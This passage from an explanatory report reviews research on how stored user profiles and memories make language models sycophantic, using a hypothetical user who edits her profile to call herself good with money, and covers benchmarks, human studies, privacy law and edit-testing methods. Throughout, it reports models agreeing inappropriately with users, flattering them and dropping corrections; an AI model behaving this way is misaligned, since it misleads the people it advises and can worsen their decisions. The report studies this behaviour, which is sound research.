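These changes are in percentage points, although they are printed in the paper with a percent sign. They come from a linear regression in which a sycophantic answer counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. Gemini's rate of sycophantic answers therefore rose from 30% to about 75%. A relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to 43.5%. The 75% is approximate because the regression also adjusts for the students' gender and politics, among other things.

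In three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the full conversation it was based on. Training models to be warmer also made them agree more, but that required changing their weights. But the researchers supplied each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suggest this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Some models also became more sycophantic after long synthetic conversations with nothing about the user in them, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

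The contents mattered more in a separate test of political explanations. Students rated how closely explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini reflected their own views. Giving the models the conversation as context did not significantly change the ratings on average, but the explanations moved closer to a student's views when the model could infer those views accurately.

### Telling warranted agreement from flattery

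Jain and colleagues could treat agreement as a mistake because the user was at fault in every scenario, but in ordinary use people are often right. If Mara says she can't afford a $450 payment, an assistant that agrees with her is not flattering her. A model that disputed everything would score best on a test that counted all agreement as sycophancy.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) labelled each claim's validity before testing any model. They used a language model as the grader and had it count only inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction or doubt. The grader agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 answers.

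The researchers, who work at Meta, used this grader with a set of 3,298 test messages called SycoDrift. Each message tries to draw a model into agreeing with one of 953 invented people. They gave the messages to 14 models, with different material placed before them:

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the person asking | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.35 points (not significant) |
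| Long text about mathematics, science and programming | −1.45 points |
| Profile of the person asking, then the long technical text | +2.42 points |
| Long conversation with the person asking | +1.70 points |
| Profile of the person asking, then that conversation | +3.53 points |

The matching profile raised the average rate from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was largest when the profile came directly before the question, and smaller when about 32,000 tokens of other text separated them. A profile added only at the start of a long chat may therefore affect the assistant's answers less by the end.

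Claims about the self are the closest category to "good with money". Models agreed inappropriately with 29.8% of these claims without a profile, and a matching profile added 6.02 points. For factual claims, the rate started lower, at 16.6%, and rose by 5.15 points. It rose most for claims about the nature of AI, by 11.61 points. Models were therefore already prone to agreeing inappropriately with self-descriptions before they received a profile, but the profile's effect on these claims was not unusually large.

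The result for mismatched profiles suggests that a profile has little effect unless it fits the question. "Good with money" would then affect the answer when Mara asks about a loan, but probably not when she asks about a sore knee.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also scored each invented person's wish for validation, using descriptions such as "finds disagreement uncomfortable". Without a profile, inappropriate agreement was slightly lower in replies to messages written for people with higher scores. With a matching profile, this difference disappeared. Describing someone as wanting agreement may therefore make a model more agreeable, but the same descriptions had shaped the messages, so the comparison cannot isolate their effect. These profiles also described people as wanting praise, rather than praising them.

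The models answered with extended reasoning switched off, and the people and their messages were synthetic. The increase of nearly seven points shows that profiles can cause inappropriate agreement, but not how often they do in everyday use.

### Profiles compared with retrieved conversations

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separated the effect of a profile from that of retrieved conversations. A language model scored how well answers from 13 models resisted drifting towards the user's preferences, on a scale where 100 is best. The averages across the models were as follows:

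| Personal information supplied | Average resistance to sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9 |
| Retrieved conversations only | 67.3 |
| Profile only | 30.9 |
| Profile and retrieved conversations | 25.3 |

The profile had by far the larger effect, and adding retrieved conversations worsened the average only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55.1 without personal information to 0.9 with a profile. These drops look much larger than those in SycoDrift, but the two scales measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared each answer with a general one and counted movement towards the user's preferences. Unlike the Meta researchers, they did not label whether each claim was valid. Some of the drop may therefore reflect personalisation that a user would reasonably want.

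The researchers also took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles led to sycophancy. Only 5.5% depended on particular profiles, with no more than a quarter of the profiles leading to sycophancy. The other 36.7% fell in between.

The contents of a profile still matter. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, for example from favouring option A to favouring option B, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Having any profile may make a model more agreeable, while the profile's contents determine what the model agrees with. If so, Edit 3 might leave the assistant about as agreeable as before but change what it supports, from Mara's caution about debt to her confidence.

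This seems to conflict with SycoDrift, where another person's profile had almost no effect. The difference may be because a profile affects the answer only if it contains something relevant to the question. The hidden-costs study paired its questions with preferences from the same area of life, whereas SycoDrift's mismatched profiles described people as unlike the speaker as possible.

### Self-images and claims of expertise

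*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested stored memories that more closely resemble Mara's new line. In some of its 200 sycophancy cases, the question prompts the model to affirm how the user sees herself. Models failed an average of 94.9% of these cases, slightly more than the 92.0% for cases where the user claimed expertise. The failure rate was highest on financial questions, at 98.6%, but there were only four.

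These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic. In a control without memories, the models failed much less often. The study therefore shows that a stored self-image can produce undue agreement, but not how common this is or whether a more flattering self-image makes it worse.

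*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) varied how expert users claimed to be. When users stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The claimed level of expertise (beginner, intermediate or advanced) changed that rate by no more than 4.4 points in any model. Claiming expertise may therefore add little once a user has stated her opinion. But Mara's question about the loan contains no opinion, so the line in her profile might be the model's only clue to the answer she hopes for.

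### When the correction goes missing

Adding a profile or a boast resembles only half of Edit 3, because Mara also deletes the missed payments. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, studied a similar loss of evidence caused by software. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked models a related question, giving them either the whole conversation or only the memories a commercial system had extracted from it.

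On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 changed a correct answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when given the whole conversation and in 41.2% when given memories from Mem0. On scientific and medical questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. The extraction step tended to keep the user's misconception and discard the context that corrected it.

A second experiment separated the effect of missing context from the effect of calling something a memory. On the moral dilemmas, providing the whole conversation with minimal instructions produced sycophancy in 12.6% of cases. Presenting the same conversation as memories raised this to 21.4%, and replacing it with extracted memories raised it to 31.2%. Both the memory label and the loss of context therefore seem to increase sycophancy.

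Sycophancy fell most when users retracted the misconception themselves. With Mem0, criticism from the assistant made almost no difference if the user held on to the misconception, and the sycophancy rate was 42.1%. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction. Memories based on correct beliefs also helped models correct their own wrong answers, so the effect of a stored statement evidently depends on its accuracy.

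### An experiment with edited profiles

None of these studies tested profiles that users had made more flattering. Jain and colleagues used profiles distilled from real conversations, while the others relied wholly or partly on synthetic users or memories. No published study appears to vary how flattering a stored profile is while keeping the user's actual circumstances the same. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) comes close, but it varies the user's claimed expertise and status in the message itself.

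The missing experiment would give a model four versions of Mara's profile, with and without the missed payments and with and without the praise. These invented results show the share of answers that might encourage her to take the loan:

| | Without "good with money" | With "good with money" |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments on record | 20% | 30% |
| No record of missed payments | 50% | 70% |

Edit 3 moves Mara from the top left to the bottom right, an increase of 50 points. Deleting the record of missed payments adds 30 points, and the praise then adds the other 20. If the record stays, the praise adds only 10. With results like these, keeping the record alongside the praise would prevent most of the harm.

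Other versions of the experiment could vary the strength of the praise, from "usually pays bills on time" to "exceptionally good with money". An unrelated compliment, such as "excellent cook", would test whether any praise makes the model more agreeable. The experiment would also need users who really are good with money, because the model might be right to encourage them.

Researchers would also have to distinguish a model that flatters Mara from one that she has misinformed. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) provides a suitable measure, the gap between a model's independent evaluation and what it tells the user. A model that independently rates the loan as risky but encourages Mara anyway is flattering her. If it rates the loan as safe both independently and when talking to Mara, she has probably misinformed it by editing the profile.

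The experiment would need around 600 independent answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22% to 29% at the 5% significance level. That rise is about the size of the SycoDrift effect. In a second stage, researchers could let real users edit profiles drawn from their own chats, then compare the model's advice before and after the edits. Bank statements or a landlord's ledger would show which edits had made a profile less accurate.

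### Ways to reduce the effect

Researchers have tested several remedies on ordinary memories and profiles. The results in this table come from different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Effect on sycophancy | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | Fell from 41.0% to 26.5% on moral dilemmas | Accuracy on a memory test fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
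| Include the assistant's replies when extracting memories | Fell from 41.0% to 20.3% | Typically recorded the user's misconception and the assistant's correction as one conflicting view held by the user |
| Store a summary of the conversation instead of separate memories | Fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | The tested version could not reconcile new information with old summaries |
| Use only memories very similar to the question | Failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
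| Have another model choose the memories | Almost no change | Failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27% |
| Have the model first consider whether it needs the personal information | GPT-5.4-mini's resistance score rose from 20.3 to 48.0 | An extra reasoning step, and the score remained far below the 99.5 it reached without personal information |

The first three rows come from Bensal and colleagues, who tested these remedies only on Mem0. Summaries worked best and slightly improved accuracy on the memory test, so remembering the user does not have to make a model more sycophantic. But the researchers expect summaries to get worse as a history grows and its statements contradict each other.

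The next two rows come from Pulipaka and colleagues. The strict similarity rule reduced sycophancy mainly by withholding memories, including most of the useful ones. OP-Bench found a similar trade-off between preventing intrusive memories and recalling useful ones. The similarity rule might not help Mara, because "good with money" is closely related to a question about a loan. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with a prompt refined by an automated search that used examples of failures. The prompt told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. This gave a better balance than telling the model to ignore memories by default.

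Wang and colleagues found that the last remedy greatly reduced irrelevant mentions of personal details, but sycophancy remained common. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, for example, improved from 14.9 to only 34.0, compared with 99.8 without personal information. A profile can evidently still influence an answer when the model doesn't mention it.

These remedies change how a model selects or interprets the information it receives, but they cannot restore a fact that Mara has deleted everywhere. A warning might stop the assistant from treating "good with money" as proven, but it would still have no record of the missed payments. If the assistant were instructed to ask about recent bills before advising on any loan, it could recover that fact, provided she answered truthfully. None of these studies tested such an instruction.

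## What flattery does to the user, and how much control users should have

If a flattering profile leads the assistant to approve the car loan, the harm depends on what Mara does next. She may discount the approval, sign the contract, or become more confident in her own judgement. Researchers have tested how people respond to sycophantic AI, but the sycophancy in those experiments came from the chatbot's instructions, not from a profile the user had edited.

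### Effects of a single conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how ratings after sycophantic replies differed from ratings after critical ones.

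| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author changed these effects significantly. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, the researchers say they deliberately asked for conflicts with fairly low stakes.

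The evidence for dependence is weaker. Participants said they were about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions, but the researchers did not observe whether they did. The experiments also lacked a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may be due to criticism making people more apologetic. Each participant had only one session, so the results do not show how long the effects last.

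In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions and self-ratings across three experiments with 3,285 people. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views on a topic such as gun control, and others to one that challenged those views. A control group talked about dogs and cats. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the challenging chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme. A chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

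The validating chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This result is the closest to Edit 3, because "good with money" is also a self-rating.

The third experiment varied whether the chatbots supplied facts. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that one-sided facts were the main cause of the attitude change, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that compliments Mara and then lists the risks of the loan may therefore do less harm than one that leaves the risks out.

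### Effects over three weeks

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 1,364 people. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had none. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

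The sycophantic version did not noticeably change how people rated themselves against the average person, relative to the neutral version. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. When people compared themselves with specific people in their lives, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, which was also not statistically significant.

The effects on relationships were clearer. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, though they did not spend less time with other people.

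The boost that Rathje and colleagues found may fade soon after a conversation, or it may depend on the topic or the comparison group. The chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment kept no memory between conversations, so they could not repeat a stored compliment, but an assistant with "good with money" in its profile of the user could repeat it for years. The last measurements were at the end of the three weeks, so the experiment cannot show whether any effect lasted after that.

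### Why sycophantic advice can still help

Most of these experiments compared one kind of AI with another, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared sycophantic advice with no advice. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided alone.

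The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push participants apart. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought participants together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than those who had no advice.

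Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn from the information in the advice and allow for its usual bias. With invented figures, suppose Mara thinks a loan is equally likely to be safe or risky. An honest adviser approves 80% of safe loans and 20% of risky ones, so its approval should make her 80% confident that the loan is safe. A sycophantic adviser approves 95% of safe loans and 76% of risky ones. Its approval should raise her confidence only to

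0.95 / (0.95 + 0.76) ≈ 56%.

Mara can still learn a little from the approval if she knows about the bias. But if she mistakes the adviser for an honest one, she will be 80% confident when she should be 56%. Many people seem to make this mistake. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". After Edit 3, Mara would also have to remember that she wrote the praise herself, perhaps months earlier.

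Sycophantic advice can therefore be better than no advice and worse than candid advice. To judge Edit 3, Mara needs to compare the same assistant before and after the edit. In the economic experiment, more sycophancy reduced the benefit of advice. The benefit may also depend on the task. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this experiment as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

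Findings also differ on how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood. But participants in the economic experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may want some validation, but no more than current assistants already give.

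### Reported cases of delusion

News reports and lawsuits describe much more serious harm, including people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and some who harmed themselves or died by suicide. These cases deserve investigation, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs or how much a chatbot contributed to it. For example, someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. The experiments above did not study delusions, so their mostly small average effects don't show whether a few people are severely harmed.

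United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a theoretical model from researchers at MIT in which a sycophantic AI can lead even an ideal reasoner into a false belief. The user proposes an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version. The model offers a possible mechanism but no evidence about any patient. Conlon and Schwardmann's model gives more reason for hope, because its users expect the bias and correct for it.

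### Why people might edit a profile in either direction

Psychologists call the wish to see oneself favourably "self-enhancement". In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown reviewed evidence that most people hold unrealistically positive views of themselves, and argued that these views often support mental health. Other psychologists have disputed the claim about mental health. Self-enhancement would explain why Mara adds "good with money".

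Self-verification is the wish for others to see us as we see ourselves, even when that view is unflattering. William Swann and Stephen Read found in *Self-Verification Processes* (1981) that people seek feedback that confirms their self-image. In *Why People Self-Verify* (1992), Swann, Alan Stein-Seroussi and Brian Giesler offered people a choice of partners who had supposedly evaluated them. Those with negative views of themselves tended to choose the partner who thought poorly of them.

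The two motives can conflict. In a 1987 experiment by Swann and colleagues, people with negative self-views felt worse after unfavourable feedback but considered it more accurate. A user like this might enjoy a compliment in her profile and still delete it because it doesn't sound like her.

Edits can make a profile too harsh as well as too kind. If Mara wrote "hopeless with money" in her profile after one bad year, an agreeable assistant might talk her out of a loan she could easily afford. A test that measured only undue praise would miss this.

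There is little direct evidence about how people revise their descriptions of themselves for an AI. Zheng and colleagues studied 22 ChatLab users, some of whom built chatbots as mirrors of themselves, while others built chatbots to help them confront sources of stress. Both groups chose what the chatbot knew about them, but the study did not measure whether their descriptions were accurate.

Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, examined what happens when an AI makes the revision. In a single session, 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about a stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person with a more constructive outlook. Participants rated both versions on scales from 1 to 5:

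| Rating | Average change after the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Fits the person I aspire to be | +0.61 |
| Fits who I am now | −1.29 |
| Feels like my own text | −1.93 |

Negative feelings also fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale. But participants who edited the rewritten text often made it less positive. One removed a promise to "commit" to embracing their identity because it sounded too certain. Another said the positive tone made their dark side seem darker. This fits self-verification, although some objected only because the AI had misunderstood them or used phrases they would never use. The study had no comparison group and did not involve stored profiles. People might also feel more attached to praise they have written themselves.

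### A possible feedback loop

These findings suggest how one flattering edit could lead to another. Mara makes her profile more flattering, the assistant agrees with her more, she thinks more highly of her financial judgement, and she then changes "good with money" to "excellent investor". The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The user makes the profile more flattering | Plausible from research on self-enhancement, but nobody has measured how often it happens |
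| The model agrees more | Tested for profiles in general, but not for profiles that users had made more flattering |
| The user's self-view changes | Rathje and colleagues found a rise in self-ratings after short chats, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear rise over three weeks |
| The new self-view prompts another edit | Not tested |

No experiment has followed the whole loop, and its effects would not necessarily grow without limit. Suppose each edit eventually leads to another that is r times as large. If r is below 1, the edits add up to 1/(1 − r) times the first. With r = 0.3, the loop would enlarge Mara's original change by about 43% and then fade out. The total would keep growing only if r were 1 or more. Since r depends on every step in the loop, one step with a weak effect is enough to keep it small.

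The three-week result suggests that the link from agreement to self-view is weak for most people. Self-verification could also stop the loop, because Mara might tone down praise that no longer sounded like her. A few users could still have a much higher r than average, and a study reporting only averages could miss them.

Testing the loop would require observing edits over several months. Researchers could randomly assign users to assistants that either use or ignore self-descriptions, then compare the users' later edits and self-ratings. They should choose the self-ratings carefully because, for example, feeling in the right after a quarrel is different from believing oneself more intelligent than average. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers, identified six ways researchers define the self.

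### The case for wide control

Assistants make wrong inferences, and some do much more harm than a mistaken belief that a parent loves golf. An assistant might infer that a user is depressed from a few late-night messages, or that the user has a drinking problem from a question about a friend's drinking. Such a guess could affect later answers on unrelated matters. The user is usually best placed to recognise the mistake, and should not have to prove it to a company.

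A correct record can also become unfair as a person changes. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that people depend on one another to forget. Old embarrassments fade, making it easier to forgive and start again, whereas software keeps everything unless someone designs it to forget. They imagine a financial assistant that reminds a user how much she regretted last January's impulsive purchases. The reminder may help her, but it also makes the assistant the authority on a past she remembers less well. They also expect people to censor themselves if they know an AI remembers everything. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer these effects as hypotheses to test.

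An inaccurate description can sometimes help too. One participant in the study by Yang and colleagues said that reading the rewritten account aloud sounded like affirming "I will do this", and felt moved to act. Mara might find it easier to stick to a budget if her assistant treated her as someone who could do it.

Perhaps the best argument for letting Mara delete the missed payments is that she never had to mention them. If she was free not to tell the assistant about them, it is hard to see why she should lose that freedom for good by telling it once.

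European law supports much of this. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement of their own. Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on and it has no other legal basis for keeping the data. Exceptions include data that a company needs for a legal claim.

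If the GDPR applied to Mara, it would treat the two halves of Edit 3 differently. Under Article 17, she could probably have the missed payments erased from the assistant's memory, though not from her landlord's ledger. But the record of them is accurate, so Article 16 would not entitle her to replace it with a false one. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that the right to correction does not let the candidate change wrong answers afterwards. Mara might be able to add "good with money" as her own statement, but neither article would require the assistant to agree with it.

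### The case for limits, and the replies

Someone who agrees that users should be able to delete information can still object to flattering additions, because these may stop the assistant from asking about what it no longer knows. Mara's freedom to keep her finances private does not by itself justify an instruction that makes the assistant's advice worse.

The edit may also work against what Mara wants later. In spring she wants to stop seeing a painful record, but by autumn she wants to know whether she can afford a car. She may have forgotten the edit by then, or not realise that it affects the answer. A defender of wide control could reply that the assistant should remind her of the edit rather than refuse to make it. The assistant could tell her that its view of her finances rests on her own description and ask whether she has missed any payments.

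Other people can suffer too. In the experiments on conflicts, the person who did not get an apology had no say in how the chatbot behaved. A partner who shares Mara's bank account would have a similar complaint about the loan. But people have always been free to tell their friends one-sided stories. The complaint is about poor advice, which a company can improve without forcing Mara to keep a record.

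Limits on user edits are easiest to justify when illness affects the user's judgement. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder asks her assistant to question large purchases, then deletes that request during a manic episode. To block the deletion, the company would have to infer that she was ill, which is the kind of sensitive guess that users most want to control. It would be better to let her decide, while she is well, that any deletion of the request will take effect only after a week.

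Someone would also have to enforce the limits. A company that could reject "flattering" edits would have to judge its customers' characters, and might keep records for commercial reasons while claiming to protect the user. But leaving everything to users will probably not prevent sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their participants' choices that offering different response styles is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will have to change the models.

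On balance, users should control what an assistant stores about them, but the assistant should not base its conclusions solely on how they describe themselves. For example, Mara could delete the record of her missed payments and describe herself as good with money, but the assistant would still ask about her bills before advising her on a loan.

### Designs that combine control and candour

Three designs could help to keep self-descriptions from passing as facts.

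| Design | What Mara would see after Edit 3 | Main weakness | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fields for facts and aspirations | "Good with money" under "How I see myself" or "What I'm working towards" | The model may ignore the label, or Mara may use the wrong field | Warnings that memories may be opinions, which reduced sycophancy, but not separate fields |
| A visible source for each record | "Good with money: written by you on 3 May" | She may not look at it, and the list of sources may be incomplete | Products already show some sources, but no experiment covered here tested their effect on flattery |
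| A second answer without the profile | The usual advice beside a general answer | The general answer lacks useful facts and may be sycophantic too | Models with and without profiles, but not users who see both answers |

Separate fields for facts and aspirations would let Mara enter "good with money" as an aspiration. She could still enter it as a fact, so the software might ask her what she bases it on. An answer like "I've paid every bill on time since June" would be more useful to the assistant than praise.

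Showing the source of a statement would remind Mara that the assistant is repeating her own opinion, but the reminder may not weaken the statement's effect on her. In the conflict experiments, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. The source label may do more good if the model receives it as well.

A second answer could reveal an influence Mara would otherwise miss. If the usual answer recommends the loan and the general one asks about unpaid bills, she can see that something in her profile may have caused the difference. But two answers to the same question can differ by chance, so the software should compare several of each before attributing the difference to the profile.

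Judging by the SycoDrift tests, the second answer would also still be sycophantic, because removing the profile would eliminate only about a quarter of the inappropriate agreement. This general answer also cannot mention the payments that Mara deleted, so it helps her only if it includes the question that the usual answer left out.

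## Checking an edit and undoing it

Comparing answers with and without a profile tests for flattery, which is only one possible effect of an edit. Whoever accepts or rejects the edit also needs to know whether it took effect and what else it changed. A developer makes that decision for edits to the weights. If the edit is to text, software could run most of the checks and ask the user a question or two.

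### A procedure for accepting or rejecting an edit

1. **Record what the user meant.** Mara moved last week, so Edit 1 reports a change, and Seattle remains her former home.
2. **List the required changes.** After Edit 1 these include her sales tax and nearby shops. Where a change is only likely, as with her dentist, the right answer is a question to Mara.
3. **List what must stay.** This includes her job, her taste in films and the assistant's willingness to point out errors.
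4. **Choose where to write the edit.** A home city may change again, so it belongs in dated text. Weights make sense only if the edit has to work when no text about the user reaches the model.
5. **Save the old state and test it.** Without answers from before the edit, nobody can tell new mistakes from old ones.
6. **Edit a copy, repeat the tests and decide.** The developer should set the limits in advance, for example no failed direct questions and a fall of at most two points in general ability.

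The tests should run on a copy because a test can alter the memory it examines. Saleh and colleagues let an assistant save a deleted secret again after a question had led it to reveal the secret. With Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the number of secrets the assistant repeated in a new conversation from 64 to all 76. Two other models showed no consistent increase.

### Test questions for Mara's edits

| Questions | Edit 1: Portland | Edit 2: gentle feedback | Edit 3: "good with money" | What a failure suggests |
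|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where do I live? | How do I like feedback? | Have I missed any rent payments? | The edit did not take effect |
| Reworded | Which city is home for me? | Should you soften criticism for me? | Was I ever late paying my landlord? | The edit depends on particular words |
| Implied | What would a $1,050 bicycle cost me near home? | What do you think of my cover letter? | Can I afford $450 a month for a car? | The assistant has missed a consequence |
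| Assuming the old state | Since I live in Seattle, which library can I join? | Since I like blunt feedback, which writing group would suit me? | How many rent payments did I miss this year? | An old record survives, or the model accepts whatever a question assumes |
| Unrelated facts about Mara | What is my job? | Where do I live? | Which films do I like? | Spillover |
| General ability | Mathematics, reading and programming | The same set | The same set | Drift |
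| Requests for criticism, with and without the profile | Check a builder's quote | Check a spreadsheet with five planted errors | Check a car loan contract | The assistant has become too agreeable |

When asked the direct question for Edit 3, the assistant should reply that it has no record of her payments. Answering "No, you have always paid on time" would be a failure.

Patterns across the rows help to locate a fault. If the model answers the direct questions correctly but gets the implied ones wrong, the edit has changed a phrase but not what follows from it, and the RippleEdits criteria can help identify which kind of consequence is missing. If the model fails only the questions that assume the old state, as often happened with STALE's loaded questions, the store may be correct and the model may be too ready to accept what the question assumes.

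Requests for criticism need four sets of answers, with and without the profile, both before and after the edit. An edit to the profile cannot affect answers written without it, so any difference between the two sets written without it comes from chance. If the assistant repeatedly finds fewer errors with the profile than without it, the profile is the likely cause. A free-text audit like that of Pope and colleagues can then look for changes that the prepared questions don't cover.

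### How many questions a test needs

Suppose the unedited model answers 90% of questions correctly and the edited one 85%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

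where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85,

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 683.

A fall to 80% would take only about 200 questions per version, but a fall to 89% would take about 14,700.

Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number, because some questions are hard for both and some are easy for both. Only questions on which the versions differ provide evidence of a change. Let b be the share that only the unedited model gets right and c the share that only the edited model gets right. The number of questions is then

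n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

If the edit breaks 7% of the answers and repairs 2%, accuracy falls by five points, and the test needs about 280 questions put to both versions to detect the drop. It needs fewer questions when the two versions agree more closely. If their answers were unrelated, the same drop would come from 13.5% broken and 8.5% repaired, and the test would need about 690 questions.

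In the StateAuditor experiment, both versions answered the same 1,200 STALE questions. The five-point gain that Sun and He found had a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 7.2. Treating the answers as two separate samples would have widened that interval to roughly 1.4 to 8.6.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Five rewordings of "Where does Mara live?" are not, since a model that fails one will probably fail others. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the five carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent questions. Testing several groups of questions also raises the chance of a false alarm. With seven independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%.

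A small test that finds no significant damage proves little. If a developer draws 30 of Mara's facts at random from a very large collection and the edited model gets all 30 right, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. But if Mara's store holds only a few hundred records, the developer can test every one.

Averages across users can hide harm to individual users. Suppose an editing method raises accuracy by two points for 95 users out of 100 and lowers it by 30 points for the other five. The average still rises by 0.4 points. In PersonaEdit, adding edits to the fullest prompt raised average accuracy, but Huang and colleagues found gains for only 25 of the 30 respondents. A developer should look at the worst results as well as the average, and retest those users' models with new questions, because the lowest of many scores is often partly due to chance.

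### What happens as edits accumulate

An edit can pass every test and fail later, when other edits disturb it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested this by applying up to 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, after about 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier ones, fail the language tasks and stop taking in new edits. With MEMIT, the decline was also gradual at first and then sudden.

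The researchers called updates that ruined the model "disabling edits". On average, these moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. Part of the problem was ROME's software. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) tested a corrected implementation on 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and found far fewer updates large enough to be disabling.

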